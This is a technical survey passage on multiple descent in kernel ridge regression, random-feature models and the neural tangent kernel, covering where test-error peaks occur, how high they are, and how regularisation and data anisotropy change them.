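Spherical harmonics of degree 2 or more are uncorrelated but far from independent. With d = 99, all 4,949 quadratic features are functions of the same 99 numbers. Misiakiewicz gives an example of how such dependence could break the Marchenko–Pastur law. The coordinates are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature is a product of r distinct coordinates from the first d − 1, multiplied by (x_d − 1)/√2. These features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but they are all zero whenever the last coordinate is 1. About half the rows of the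 table are therefore zero, and the law fails.

Spherical harmonics do not have this defect, because each one depends (exactly or approximately) on only a few coordinates and no single coordinate affects them all. Misiakiewicz and Xiao and colleagues use this to prove that the eigenvalues of YᵣᵀYᵣ/n follow the Marchenko–Pastur law at every degree r, with q = N(d,r)/n. By earlier results in random matrix theory, the law holds for tables with independent rows if, for every fixed matrix A of bounded size, yᵀAy/N is close to its average for a random row y. Spherical harmonics meet this condition because most pairs of degree-r features share no coordinates and are nearly independent, and the pairs that overlap are too few to matter.

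Misiakiewicz's proof also covers inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, a case that the theorem by Liang and colleagues excludes.

### The variance formula

The problem has now become ridge regression on N(d,r) features with the effective ridge as its penalty. Squaring the noise multiplier of ridge regression, s/(s² + penalty) for singular value s, and summing over the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum gives the variance

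σ² · χ_V(q, ξᵣ), where χ_V(q, ξ) = qξ² ∫ t/(1 + ξt)² μ_q(t) dt and ξᵣ = hᵣ² / (q(λ + h₍>ᵣ₎²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ξᵣ measures the weight of the critical degree relative to the effective ridge. Xiao and colleagues call ξᵣ the effective regularization, although a larger ξᵣ means weaker regularization.

The integral has a closed form. With A = 1 + q + 1/ξ,

χ_V(q, ξ) = ½ · (A/√(A² − 4q) − 1).

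When q is small, this is close to q = N(d,r)/n. When q is large, it is close to n/N(d,r) times a constant that depends on the kernel. These are the two terms of the upper bound, with the correct feature counts and constants.

If the kernel has no weight above degree r and there is no explicit penalty, 1/ξ is zero. For r = 1, where q = d/n, the formula then reduces to the curve of Hastie and colleagues for linear regression with isotropic features, including the infinite peak at d = n. A polynomial kernel of higher degree r has the same infinite peak where N(d,r), its number of top-degree features, equals the number of samples.

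The agreement extends beyond the variance. Misiakiewicz proved that, in the limit, kernel ridge regression has the same test error as linear ridge regression on independent Gaussian features with the same variances as the kernel's own features. Physicists had earlier derived such formulas by assuming an equivalence of this kind, and Hu and Lu proved the assumption for their setting.

### The height of each peak

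At q = 1, where the number of samples equals the number of critical features, the formula becomes

χ_V(1, ξ) = (s − 1)²/(4s), with s = √(1 + 4ξ).

| ξ at q = 1 | s | χ_V | √ξ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 110 | 21 | 4.76 | 5.24 |

For large ξ the height is about √ξ/2 − 1/2, so doubling a high peak requires roughly quadrupling ξ, the ratio of critical weight to effective ridge. The square root comes from the small eigenvalues. An eigenvalue t adds ξ²t/(1 + ξt)² to the sum, and this term is largest at t = 1/ξ, where it equals ξ/4. The share of eigenvalues that small is proportional to 1/√ξ, so their combined contribution grows like √ξ.

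Misiakiewicz and Xiao et al. both place the peak at q = 1, which is accurate for high peaks but less accurate for low ones. Let ρ = (λ + h₍>ᵣ₎²)/hᵣ², which equals 1/ξ at q = 1. Maximising the closed form over q gives a peak at n = (1 + ρ)·N(d,r) with height (√(1 + 1/ρ) − 1)/2. For ρ = 1/110, the peak shifts by less than 1%. For ρ = 1/2, the curve reaches 0.37 at n = 1.5·N(d,r), compared with 0.33 at n = N(d,r).

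Hu and Lu give an example in which one kernel produces three very different peaks. The kernel is 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/30 with t = x·z/d, and the explicit penalty is 0.0001.

- At degree 1, the quadratic and cubic terms supply an effective ridge of 0.53. This gives ξ ≈ 1.9 and χ_V ≈ 0.31.
- At degree 2, only the cubic term is left to act as a penalty. The effective ridge is 0.033, ξ is about 15 and χ_V is about 1.5.
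- At degree 3 nothing remains except the explicit penalty, so ξ is about 333 and χ_V about 8.6.

Their plot of the test error shows no peak at the first transition, a slight one at the second and a pronounced one at the third. The label noise was the same throughout.

### Peak positions for 5,000 samples

The formula depends on n and d only through q and the kernel's weights, so it describes the curve whether n or d varies. With n fixed at 5,000, the variance peaks each time the number of features of some degree reaches about 5,000 as d grows. Xiao and colleagues found that at moderate sizes, counting the features of all degrees from 1 to r, a total they write as N(d,≤r), is more accurate than counting only those of degree r. The difference disappears as d grows.

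| Degree r | d at which dʳ = 5000 | d at which N(d,≤r) ≈ 5000 | χ_V at q = 1, exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5000 | 5000 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 71 | 99 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 17 | 29 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.61 |

The two columns of dimensions differ because of the factor r! in N(d,r) ≈ dʳ/r!. There are dʳ ways to pick r coordinates in order, but x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same feature, so a product of r different coordinates is counted r! times. Solving dʳ/r! = n gives d = (r!·n)^(1/r), which is 1.41 times n^(1/r) for r = 2 and 1.82 times for r = 3.

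An upper bound with an unspecified constant does not show this factor, because the factor does not change the exponent. On a logarithmic axis, its effect on the peak's position shrinks slowly as the sample size grows. For r = 2, the ratio log d/log n at the peak is 0.54 with 5,000 samples and 0.525 with a million, and it tends to 0.5.

The last column uses the exponential kernel's high-dimensional weights, so the value for degree 4, where d is only 16, is a rough guide. All four peaks are low because each degree of the exponential series has a substantial tail above it. With penalties this strong, the peaks also move to somewhat smaller dimensions, about 82 for degree 2 and 26 for degree 3. A kernel with a weaker tail peaks closer to 99 and 29.

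### The bias falls one degree at a time

Away from the critical sample sizes, the part of the test error not due to variance follows a simple rule. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved it for inputs on the sphere. If n lies between d^(r+δ) and d^(r+1−δ) for some small positive δ, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target made up of polynomials of degree r or less, and nothing of the rest. No method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can do better at that sample size, and a penalty close to zero is enough to attain the optimum.

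Let Fₖ² be the mean square of the target's degree-k part, and let F₍>ᵣ₎² be the sum of these over all degrees above r. The error is a staircase when plotted against log n. It drops by Fᵣ² when n passes N(d,r) and stays nearly flat until n gets close to N(d,r+1).

Xiao and colleagues filled in what happens on the step itself. When n is comparable to N(d,r), the test error tends to

χ_B(q, ξᵣ)·Fᵣ² + F₍>ᵣ₎² + χ_V(q, ξᵣ)·(F₍>ᵣ₎² + σ²),

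where χ_B(q, ξ) = ∫ μ_q(t)/(1 + ξt)² dt is the share of the critical part that the model has not yet learned. It falls steadily from 1 to 0 as n grows. At q = 1 it equals 1/s, so a kernel with ξ = 2 has by then removed two thirds of the error at that degree and a kernel with ξ = 110 about 95%.

In the last term, the unlearned part of the target multiplies χ_V just as the label noise does. At n = 5,000 and d = 99, for example, the model cannot represent the cubic part of the target, and its values at the training inputs act like random errors in a regression on quadratic features. The model fits them, and small eigenvalues magnify them, just as with noise.

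Xiao and colleagues call the whole last term variance. If variance means only the error from label noise, as in the linear regression literature above, then σ²·χ_V is variance and F₍>ᵣ₎²·χ_V is part of the bias, because averaging over fresh label noise does not remove it. Misiakiewicz gives both decompositions. Under the second, the bias can have peaks, and a model trained on noiseless labels can show multiple descent. The theorem on the bias by Liang and colleagues did not rule this out.

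This example shows how much the error depends on the kernel. Suppose d = 100, there is no label noise, and the target has energy 0.5 at degree 1, 0.3 at degree 2 and 0.2 at degree 3. The staircase is at 0.5 between 100 and 5,049 samples, and at 0.2 between 5,049 and 171,600. At n = 5,049, where the number of quadratic features equals the number of samples, the formula gives the following errors.

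- The exponential kernel has ξ ≈ 2.3. The unlearned quadratic part contributes 0.09, the cubic part 0.20 and the magnified cubic part 0.08, for a total of 0.37. This is below the previous level, so the curve descends without a peak at that point.
- A kernel with ξ = 110 has contributions of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.95. The total of 1.17 is more than twice the previous level and exceeds the error of 1 that a model would make by always predicting zero.

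Whether the total error peaks at a step therefore depends on more than χ_V. Misiakiewicz describes the condition using the effective signal-to-noise ratio Fᵣ²/(F₍>ᵣ₎² + σ²). If this ratio is high, the gain from learning degree r outweighs the magnified noise and the error keeps falling. A peak can occur if the ratio or the effective ridge is small enough. The target in Hu and Lu's example had most of its energy at degree 1, which is another reason the first transition in their plot had no peak.

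### Simulations with different spectral gaps

Xiao and colleagues tested the formula by varying how quickly the kernel's weights fall from one degree to the next. They set hₖ² = Gap^(−(k−1)) for degrees 1 to 7, so each degree has Gap times the weight of the next. They call this ratio the spectral gap. At q = 1, without an explicit penalty, ξ is then about Gap − 1 at every degree except the last few. The target had energy 1/k² at degree k, and the labels had no noise.

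The main comparison uses kernels that correspond to a convolutional network with one hidden layer. Each input consists of 6 patches, each a point on a sphere in 14 dimensions. The kernel applies an inner-product kernel to each pair of corresponding patches and averages the results, so degree r has 6·N(14,r) features. The total number of features up to each degree gives possible peaks near 84, 708, 3,984 and 17,634 samples. The test error is an average over 50 runs for each of four spectral gaps.

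| Gap | ξ at q = 1 | χ_V at q = 1 | Limit formula, error at the second step | Learning curve in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.42 | falls steadily |
| 8 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.54 | falls steadily |
| 32 | 31 | 2.3 | 0.89 | several peaks |
| 128 | 127 | 5.2 | 1.62 | several peaks |

The level of the staircase just before the second step is 0.51. The error at the step is below that level with a gap of 2 and far above it with gaps of 32 and 128. With a gap of 8, the limit formula gives a slight rise and the simulation gives none. Because each patch has only 14 dimensions, the error is still falling from the first step when the second begins. To allow for this overlap, the formula that Xiao and colleagues plotted adds up the contributions of all degrees, and it matched the simulated curves at all four gaps.

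A second simulation used an ordinary inner-product kernel in 24 dimensions with a gap of 32, up to 24,000 samples, and 20 random training sets for each sample size. It separates the two predictions for where the peaks fall much better than the original simulation by Liang and colleagues. Feature counting predicts peaks near 24, 323, 2,899 and 20,149 samples, whereas powers of d would put them at 24, 576 and 13,824, with the next far outside the range. The simulated curve followed the feature-counting formula closely, even though 24 dimensions is far from the limit in which the formula is exact. Xiao and colleagues also repeated the measurement at the second peak for increasing d, with 32 runs for each value of d. The average error approached the predicted value, and the spread between runs shrank towards zero.

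These experiments strongly support the formula on data that meet its assumptions. They use only synthetic inputs and targets, so they provide little evidence about how often a practitioner would see several peaks.

### What the formulas assume

The inputs must be uniform on the sphere or, in Misiakiewicz's version, have independent coordinates that are 1 or −1 with equal probability. For convolutional kernels, each patch must be uniform on its own sphere. Hu and Lu list the uniform distribution as a limitation of their result, since Liang and colleagues' theorem allows a much wider class of inputs. More recent work, such as *Learning between the peaks* (2026), derives sharp formulas for anisotropic data.

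The kernel must give positive weight to the critical degree and enough weight to the degrees below it. Misiakiewicz also requires some weight above it, which keeps the effective ridge positive. The formulas hold in the limit where n and d grow with q fixed, and the theorems do not state how large d has to be.

The most restrictive assumption concerns the target. Misiakiewicz and Xiao et al. both allow its low-degree part to be any fixed function, but they treat the coefficients at the critical degree and above as random, with mean zero and the same variance for every feature of a given degree. Their theorems therefore describe typical targets, not every target. Hu and Lu avoid random coefficients by assuming that the target depends on the input only through one direction, as in y = g(x·w/√d) plus noise for some function g and fixed vector w. The result by Ghorbani et al. for sample sizes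 between the peaks requires neither assumption and holds for every fixed target.

Extending the exact formula to every fixed target would require showing that the matrix (YᵣᵀYᵣ/n + cI)⁻¹, for a positive constant c, acts on any given coefficient vector as it does on an average one. This kind of result, called an isotropic local law, is known for matrices with independent entries, and Misiakiewicz notes that the case r = 1 had already been settled. He left higher degrees open because the entries in each row of Yᵣ depend on each other. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, the formula matched even for a single random target, without averaging over targets, which suggests that only the proof requires averaging.

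The assumption about the target affects only the bias. The variance term σ²·χ_V depends only on the kernel matrix and the label noise, so its peaks appear whatever the target is. Misiakiewicz considers his paper the first to prove multiple descent for kernel ridge regression. He notes that Chen and colleagues had earlier constructed linear regression problems with several peaks, but regards those as specially built examples rather than a natural learning model.

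## How the kernel, the data and regularisation change the peaks

The exact variance formulas assume very regular inputs, and they give the tallest peaks when there is no penalty on large coefficients. Real data usually vary more along some directions than others, which weakens the peaks. People who fit kernels to noisy labels normally add a ridge penalty, and a well-chosen penalty removes the peaks.

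### Inputs off the sphere

Gavrilopoulos and colleagues studied inputs with independent, mean-zero, sub-Gaussian coordinates and polynomial kernels of any finite degree. For n between d^r and d^(r+1), with r below the kernel's degree, they bounded the noise part of the interpolant's error by a constant times

σ²·(d^r/n + n/d^(r+1)).

Liang and colleagues found the same two terms, but with a logarithmic factor that kept the earlier theorem from applying near the ends of the range. Well inside the range, the test error tends to the part of the target above degree r as n and d grow, which is the staircase that Ghorbani and colleagues found on the sphere.

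The main obstacle was the diagonal of the kernel matrix. On a sphere all inputs have the same length, so k(x, x) is the same for every input. With independent coordinates it varies, so Gavrilopoulos and colleagues had to prove a new inequality to show that it stays close to its average.

The theorem proves that the valleys and the staircase occur for a wide class of inputs, but it gives only an upper bound on the variance where n is comparable to d^r. It therefore does not determine the height of the peaks or prove that the variance rises there.

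### Unequal data variances at n of order d²

A more general formula gives the height. Let wᵢ be the weight that the kernel gives to feature i, where the features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, and let λ be the amount that the ridge penalty adds to the diagonal of K. Then the variance is close to

σ²·D/(n − D), with D = Σᵢ (wᵢ/(wᵢ + ν))²,

where the threshold ν solves n = λ/ν + Σᵢ wᵢ/(wᵢ + ν). A feature whose weight is far above ν adds almost 1 to D, and a feature far below ν adds almost nothing. The variance peaks when D comes close to n. On the sphere, all features of one degree have the same weight, so they cross the threshold together. If the data variances differ, the weights differ too, and the features cross one after another.

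Pandit, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Universality of Kernel Random Matrices and Kernel Regression in the Quadratic Regime*, proved a version of this formula for n of order d². They assume that the coordinates are independent, that each coordinate's first eight moments match those of a normal distribution after rescaling, and that the data variances are bounded. The kernel matrix is then within a constant times d^(−1/12), in operator norm, of a quadratic kernel matrix plus a multiple of the identity. The product of coordinates i and j gets a weight proportional to the product of their data variances. The multiple of the identity depends only on the average data variance and equals its value on the sphere if that average is 1.

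The theorem on the test error is narrower, because it requires a kernel without linear or cubic terms and a target made up of random quadratic terms. In a simulation with d = 160, a ridge penalty of 0.01 and the kernel (1 + t)², whose linear term puts it outside the theorem's conditions, the measured error still followed the formula and peaked near n = d²/2 = 12,800. The inputs were isotropic, so the simulation does not test the formula for unequal data variances.

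### Data variances that decay as a power law

The variances of image data along its principal components often fall roughly as a power of their rank. Suppose the j-th largest of d variances is proportional to j^(−η). *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) describes such data by an effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest one. It equals d for η = 0, grows like d^(1−η) for η between 0 and 1, and stays bounded for η above 1. For d = 1000 and η = 0.5, it is about 62.

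Wortsman and Loureiro showed that the gaps between the weights of features of different degrees close as η increases. With d = 1000 and isotropic data, the exponential kernel gives each linear feature a weight of about 0.001 and each quadratic feature about 0.000001. At the same d with η = 0.5, the linear weights range from 0.016 down to 0.0005, and the largest quadratic weight is 0.00026. The gap between degrees r and r + 1 disappears once η exceeds 1/(r + 1), so there is no gap between the linear and higher-degree features above η = 0.5.

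They concluded that the number of samples needed for learning depends on the effective dimension instead of d. *Learning between the peaks* shows that, for Gaussian inputs, polynomial kernels and η below 1, the variance peaks nevertheless remain at sample sizes of order d, d², d³ and so on, rather than moving to powers of the effective dimension. The weights of the degree-r features range from about d^(−r(1−η)) down to d^(−r), but the great majority are near the bottom of that range, and it takes about d^r samples for the threshold to reach them.

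The peaks get lower. The table shows the limiting height of the peak at n of order d², in units of σ², and the order of the variance at the deepest point between two peaks. Both come from the paper's equations for the exponential series cut off after the fourth power, without an explicit penalty.

| η | Effective dimension at d = 1000 | Peak height at n of order d² | Deepest valley |
|---|---|---|---|
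| 0 | 1000 | 0.42 | d^(−0.5) |
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.32 | d^(−0.5) |
| 0.75 | 19 | 0.18 | d^(−0.25) |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.07 | d^(−0.1) |

The peaks shrink because a few leading directions take up most of the data variance, leaving about (1 − η)/d for a typical direction. The weight of a typical product of r coordinates therefore falls to about (1 − η)^r times its value at η = 0. The higher degrees still add the same amount to the diagonal of K, so the penalty is larger relative to these weights. For η = 0.5 and r = 2, it is effectively four times as large. The peak also moves to smaller sample sizes, from 1.4 times the number of quadratic features at η = 0 to about 0.9 times at η = 0.75.

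This damping requires an existing penalty that it can amplify. If the kernel has no weight above the critical degree and there is no explicit ridge, the peak is infinite at every η below 1, as in linear regression with correlated features.

The last column shows that, beyond η = 0.5, the variance between the peaks goes to zero more slowly as η increases, which also flattens the curve. At η = 0.9, the limit is a poor guide to any realistic dataset because it relies on an approximation of the effective dimension that is still off by nearly a factor of two at d = 1000.

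For η above 1, the peaks disappear. The interpolant's variance tends to a constant proportional to σ²(η − 1) that does not depend on the sample size n. With a fixed positive ridge penalty, the variance falls steadily as n grows, at the rate n^(−(1−1/η)) up to logarithmic factors, which is n^(−1/2) for η = 2.

The conclusion about effective dimension does hold for the bias if the target depends mainly on the leading directions. The kernel then learns the degree-r part of the target from about d^(r(1−η)) samples. With η = 0.25, it learns the quadratic part from about d^1.5 samples, while the variance still peaks near d². On the sphere, the variance peaks as the kernel learns a new degree, and the resulting drop in bias can hide the peak. Here the kernel has already learned the quadratic part before the peak near d², so no drop in bias offsets it. If the target is spread over all directions,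 the drops in bias stay at whole powers of d.

### The Gaussian kernel and slowly growing dimension

The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/ω²) is the standard choice in practice, and its bandwidth ω sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For inputs on a sphere of radius 1, ‖x − z‖² equals 2 − 2x·z, so the kernel is exp(2x·z/ω²) times a constant that does not affect the interpolant. With ω² = 2, exp(2x·z/ω²) is the exponential kernel on rescaled inputs, so the Gaussian kernel on a sphere has the same peaks when n grows as a power of d.

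Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, asked what happens when d grows more slowly than any power of n. Let L be the number of features up to the last degree that fits below n, and U the number once the next degree is included. They bound the noise part of the error on a new noisy label by

σ² / ((1 − L/n)·(1 − n/U)).

This includes σ² for the noise in the new label. For n = 5000 and d = 292, L is 293 and U is 43,070, so the variance is at most 0.20σ². Solving the equation for ν directly gives 0.11σ² for the exponential kernel. Unlike the bound by Liang and colleagues, this one has no unspecified constant, but it relies on replacing the kernel's features with Gaussian ones, which Misiakiewicz justified for n growing as a power of d.

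Fitting the noise is harmless, meaning the variance goes to zero, only if n can be far above L and far below U at once. For small r, degree r has about d/r times as many features as the degree before it, so there is plenty of room between L and U if d grows quickly, but not if d is only log₂ n. For example, when d = 20 and n = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, there are 834,900 features up to degree 7 and 2,877,875 up to degree 8. At this rate of growth, the sample size is always within a constant factor of a peak, and Medvedev and colleagues prove that the variance cannot go to zero.

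They also found that the variance does go to zero when d = exp(√(log n)), which grows more slowly than any power of n. This result is of little use at ordinary sample sizes, because the sequence in their proof goes from d = 16 and n = 65,536 straight to d = 256 and n = 2⁶⁴. At d = 16 there are 69,768 features up to degree 6, so the sample size is still close to a peak.

If d stays fixed, no choice of bandwidth makes the interpolant consistent. The error depends on how the bandwidth compares with n^(−1/(d−1)), roughly the distance between neighbouring inputs on the sphere. If the bandwidth is much wider, the error goes to infinity. If it is much narrower, the model fits a thin spike at each training input and in the limit predicts no better than a constant zero. If it is comparable, the error stays finite but, with enough noise, exceeds that of always predicting zero.

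### Tuning the ridge penalty

An explicit ridge adds to the penalty from the kernel's high-degree components. For the kernel with ξ = 110, a ridge equal to a tenth of the critical weight lowers the variance at n = N(d,r) from 4.8σ² to 1.1σ², and one equal to the full critical weight lowers it to 0.17σ². The ridge also slows the fit. The unlearned share of the target's critical part rises from 5% to 16% with the smaller ridge and to 45% with the larger one.

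*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for certain linear regression models with isotropic data, ridge regression with the best penalty removes the peak, so test error never rises as samples or features are added. It also reports experiments in which tuned penalties reduce double descent in neural networks.

A Bayesian argument shows why this should be true for growing samples. Suppose the p coefficients were drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance ‖β‖²/p. Ridge regression with nλ = σ²p/‖β‖² then gives the best possible predictions from the data, and on average these cannot get worse with more data. If the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, the average error depends on β only through its length, so the conclusion also holds for a fixed β. The next table uses the proportional limit with p = 100, ‖β‖² = 5 and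 σ² = 1.

| Samples n | Test error without penalty | Test error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | infinite | 1.8 |
| 110 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The best value of nλ is 20 in every row, so nothing special has to happen at the interpolation threshold.

The same reasoning applies to kernel peaks on the sphere, because the formulas of Misiakiewicz and of Xiao and colleagues reduce each step to ridge regression, with the unlearned part of the target as extra noise. With Fᵣ², F₍>ᵣ₎² and hᵣ² as before, the best total penalty is

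hᵣ²·(σ² + F₍>ᵣ₎²)/Fᵣ².

This value does not depend on n, so the Bayesian argument rules out a peak at that step. If the kernel's tail is smaller, an explicit ridge can make up the difference.

The tail may also be too large, and an explicit penalty of zero or more cannot reduce it. Even then there is no peak. The total penalty would be the best one for some higher noise level, and at that level the error falls as n grows. The error also falls with no noise, because then it depends only on the unlearned share of the target. Since the error is linear in the noise variance, it falls at every level in between. The staircase is flat between the critical sample sizes, so with a tuned penalty the limiting curve never rises.

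This conclusion depends on the assumption that the target's coefficients at the critical degree and above are random. It also requires a new penalty at each step, because the best value depends on r. A single small penalty can be adequate at one degree and far too weak at the next, as in Hu and Lu's example.

Someone fitting a kernel does not know Fᵣ² or σ², but may not need them to choose the penalty. Generalised cross-validation estimates the test error from the training data alone, and Pandit and colleagues proved that this estimate converges to the true error when n is of order d², even when the data variances are unequal. Choosing the penalty with the lowest estimate is therefore a reasonable way to avoid the quadratic peak.

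### Convergence rates that oscillate while the error falls

Some papers use "multiple descent" for a different pattern, which appears even when the penalty is tuned. They study how fast the error goes to zero for targets of a given smoothness, usually measured by the source condition. A target with coefficient fᵢ on feature i satisfies this condition with exponent s if the sum of fᵢ²/wᵢ^s stays bounded as d grows. For inner-product kernels on the sphere, a feature of degree r has weight of order d^(−r), so the target's degree-r part can have a mean square of at most order d^(−rs). With s = 0 the target can be any function of bounded mean square, and a larger s means that its higher-degree parts shrink faster as d grows. The targets in the bias theorem by Liang and colleagues satisfy the condition with s = 2, which is why there was almost nothing to learn.

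In *Extending to Product Kernels*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) derived the rates for kernels that are products of one-dimensional kernels, one per coordinate. The family includes the Gaussian kernel with independent normal coordinates and kernels for inputs that are always positive. Their spectrum, like that of inner-product kernels on the sphere, has about d^r features of weight about d^(−r) at each degree r. The proof uses only these weights and no special property of the features, so it covers kernels that earlier proofs could not.

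For s = 1 and the best penalty, the rates are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Samples n | Error | Error as a power of n |
|---|---|---|
| d | d^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| d² | d^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |
| d³ | d^(−2) | n^(−2/3) |
| d⁴ | d^(−2) | n^(−1/2) |
| d⁵ | d^(−3) | n^(−3/5) |

The error falls from n = d² to d³, stays level until d⁴, and then falls again. The error never rises, but the exponent in the last column goes up and down, and Zhou and colleagues call this oscillation multiple descent. *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (2024) uses the term in the same way for inner-product kernels on the sphere. The exponent is worse at n = d⁴ than at d³ because the extra samples did not reduce the error, whereas extra samples approaching a variance peak increase it. Rates leave out constant factors, though, so they could not show a peak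 where the error only doubled.

The same papers report saturation, which means that ridge regression stops benefiting fully from a smoother target even with the best penalty. Saturation starts at s = 2 in a fixed dimension, but at s = 1 when n grows as a power of d. For example, when s = 2 and n = d², the linear part of the target has a mean square of at most order d^(−2), which is too small to justify the noise added by estimating d coefficients. The best strategy is to fit only the constant, which gives an error of order d^(−2). In ridge regression, a penalty strong enough to suppress the linear features also shrinks the constant. The best compromise has an error of order d^(−1.5), which is ten times as large for d = 100 if the constant factors are equal.

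Other ways of regularising separate strong and weak features more sharply. Lu and Li (2025) showed in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, stopped at the right time, attains the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor.

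## Extra peaks when the number of parameters grows

In the kernel curves, the model had infinitely many features, and the peaks appeared as the sample size n or the input dimension changed. A neural network has a finite number of parameters p, which we can vary while keeping the data fixed. The error can then peak at p = n, as in linear regression, and under some conditions it peaks again at a much larger p.

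### Random-feature regression

The simplest nonlinear model in which p and d vary separately is random-feature regression. It is a network with two layers of weights whose first layer is random and frozen. The first layer consists of p random vectors θᵢ with d entries each, and training fits only the coefficients aᵢ in

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · φ(θᵢ·x/√d).

The function φ is the activation, for example tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). Let Z be the n-by-p matrix of values φ(θᵢ·x/√d) at the training inputs. Fitting the coefficients is linear regression on Z, so the interpolation threshold is p = n for any d.

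When n, d and p are all large and of similar size, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. Let ζ be the squared average slope of φ over standard normal inputs, and η the average of φ². For the purpose of computing the test error,

Z ≈ √ζ · XΘᵀ/√d + √(η − ζ) · W,

where the rows of Θ are the vectors θᵢ and W is a table of independent standard normal entries. The ratio r = ζ/η measures how linear the activation is. It is 1 for a linear function, about 0.92 for tanh, 0.5 for ReLU and 0 for the absolute value.

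d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, used this split to show that such a model can overfit at two different sample sizes. At n = p the whole table Z is square, its smallest singular value approaches zero, and without a penalty the error diverges. At n = d only the linear part is in trouble. Every product θᵢ·x combines the same d coordinates, so the linear part has at most d independent directions however many features the model has. With n = d samples it would be nearly singular on its own, but W fills in the weak directions. The error therefore has a finite peak at n = d, and the smallest singular value of Z does not even have a local minimum there.

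The peak at n = d does not depend on p. If p grows while n and d stay fixed, the curve has only one peak, at p = n. If n grows while p and d stay fixed, with p larger than d, the curve can have two peaks, first at n = d and then at n = p. So the triple descent in the title comes from increasing n, not from increasing p alone.

The peak at n = d is the degree-1 kernel peak. When p is much larger than n, ZZᵀ/p approaches an inner-product kernel matrix whose linear part has weight ζ, and the nonlinear part of φ acts as an effective ridge penalty. Without an explicit penalty, the exact kernel formula gives a variance of about 1.3σ² for tanh and 0.44σ² for ReLU at n = d.

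### What each peak responds to

d'Ascoli and colleagues split the test error into a bias and three further terms, which come from the label noise, the random first layer and the random choice of training inputs. Only the noise term is variance in the sense used for linear regression above. They evaluated the split for ReLU with p = 100d, and compared several activations at p = 10d. In the noisy cases, the noise variance was five times that of the signal.

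| Change | Peak at n = d | Peak at n = p |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label noise | disappears | remains |
| Make the activation more nonlinear | shrinks | grows |
| Average 10 models with different first layers | hardly changes | falls |
| Raise the ridge parameter from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | hardly changes | falls |

Without label noise, the peak at n = p remains because the random first layer also causes errors, which the small singular values magnify. Averaging models cancels much of this error but does not help at n = d, because the average of very many models behaves like a kernel method, which also has a peak there.

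d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that a penalty cannot suppress the peak at n = d, since the nonlinearity already acts as one. Their comparison is lopsided, though. With their definition of the ridge parameter γ, the penalty adds nγ/d to every eigenvalue of ZZᵀ/p. For γ = 10⁻³ that is 0.001 at n = d but 0.1 at n = p = 100d. The nonlinear part of ReLU already adds about 0.09, so another 0.001 makes no visible difference at n = d. By the kernel formula, γ = 0.09 would lower the variance there from 0.44σ² to 0.24σ², and a tuned penalty should remove the peak as it does for any other polynomial degree.

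They also trained networks with three layers of weights to imitate a fixed random network with 100 units per layer. The inputs had 196 independent normal coordinates, the labels were as noisy as before, and training used 1,000 epochs of full-batch gradient descent. With tanh activations, the error again peaked near both n = d and n = p. ReLU made the peak at n = d much weaker. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and averaging over 10 initialisations mainly lowered the peak at n = p.

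The peak at n = d appeared early in training, and the peak at n = p appeared only late. Gradient descent on a linear model needs a time proportional to 1/λ to fit a direction with eigenvalue λ, and the directions that cause the peak at n = p have eigenvalues close to zero. Early stopping therefore works well against the peak at n = p but poorly against the one at n = d.

In random-feature regression on images of handwritten digits, both peaks stayed in the same places. At high noise, networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, instead had a broad region of high error below n = d, and their later peak occurred at a sample size that grew more slowly than p. The rule n = p therefore predicts the later peak's location well for frozen features but only roughly for networks that learn their features.

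### The neural tangent kernel at finite width

Random-feature regression fits only the second layer of the network. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) includes both layers. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight at initialisation. The neural tangent kernel comes from this linear description of training. A network with d inputs, w hidden units and one output has p = w(d + 1) weights.

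The kernel matrix is a sum K = K₁ + K₂. K₁ comes from the wd first-layer weights and has rank at most wd. K₂ comes from the w second-layer weights, has rank at most w, and is the random-feature kernel matrix. For n samples, this gives two critical widths, w = n/d and w = n, where the two rank bounds reach n.

When wd ≈ n, the full table of derivatives is nearly square and K as a whole is nearly singular. This is the usual interpolation threshold, p ≈ n, where the error peaks sharply.

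At w ≈ n, the n-by-w table of hidden activations is square and K₂ is nearly singular. K₁ has far more features than samples by then, and for large n, d and w it is close to

s²(η′ − ζ) · I + s²ζ · XXᵀ/d,

where s² is the variance of the initial second-layer weights and η′ is the average squared slope of φ. The multiple of the identity keeps all eigenvalues of K away from zero, so the error has a bump of finite height. For ReLU with s² = 1/8, the value in the simulations, the multiple is 1/32, or about 0.03. The nonlinear part of K₂ has weight 0.09, so the cushion is about a third as large. When Adlam and Pennington reduced s², K₁ shrank and the bump grew into a spike like the one at p ≈ n.

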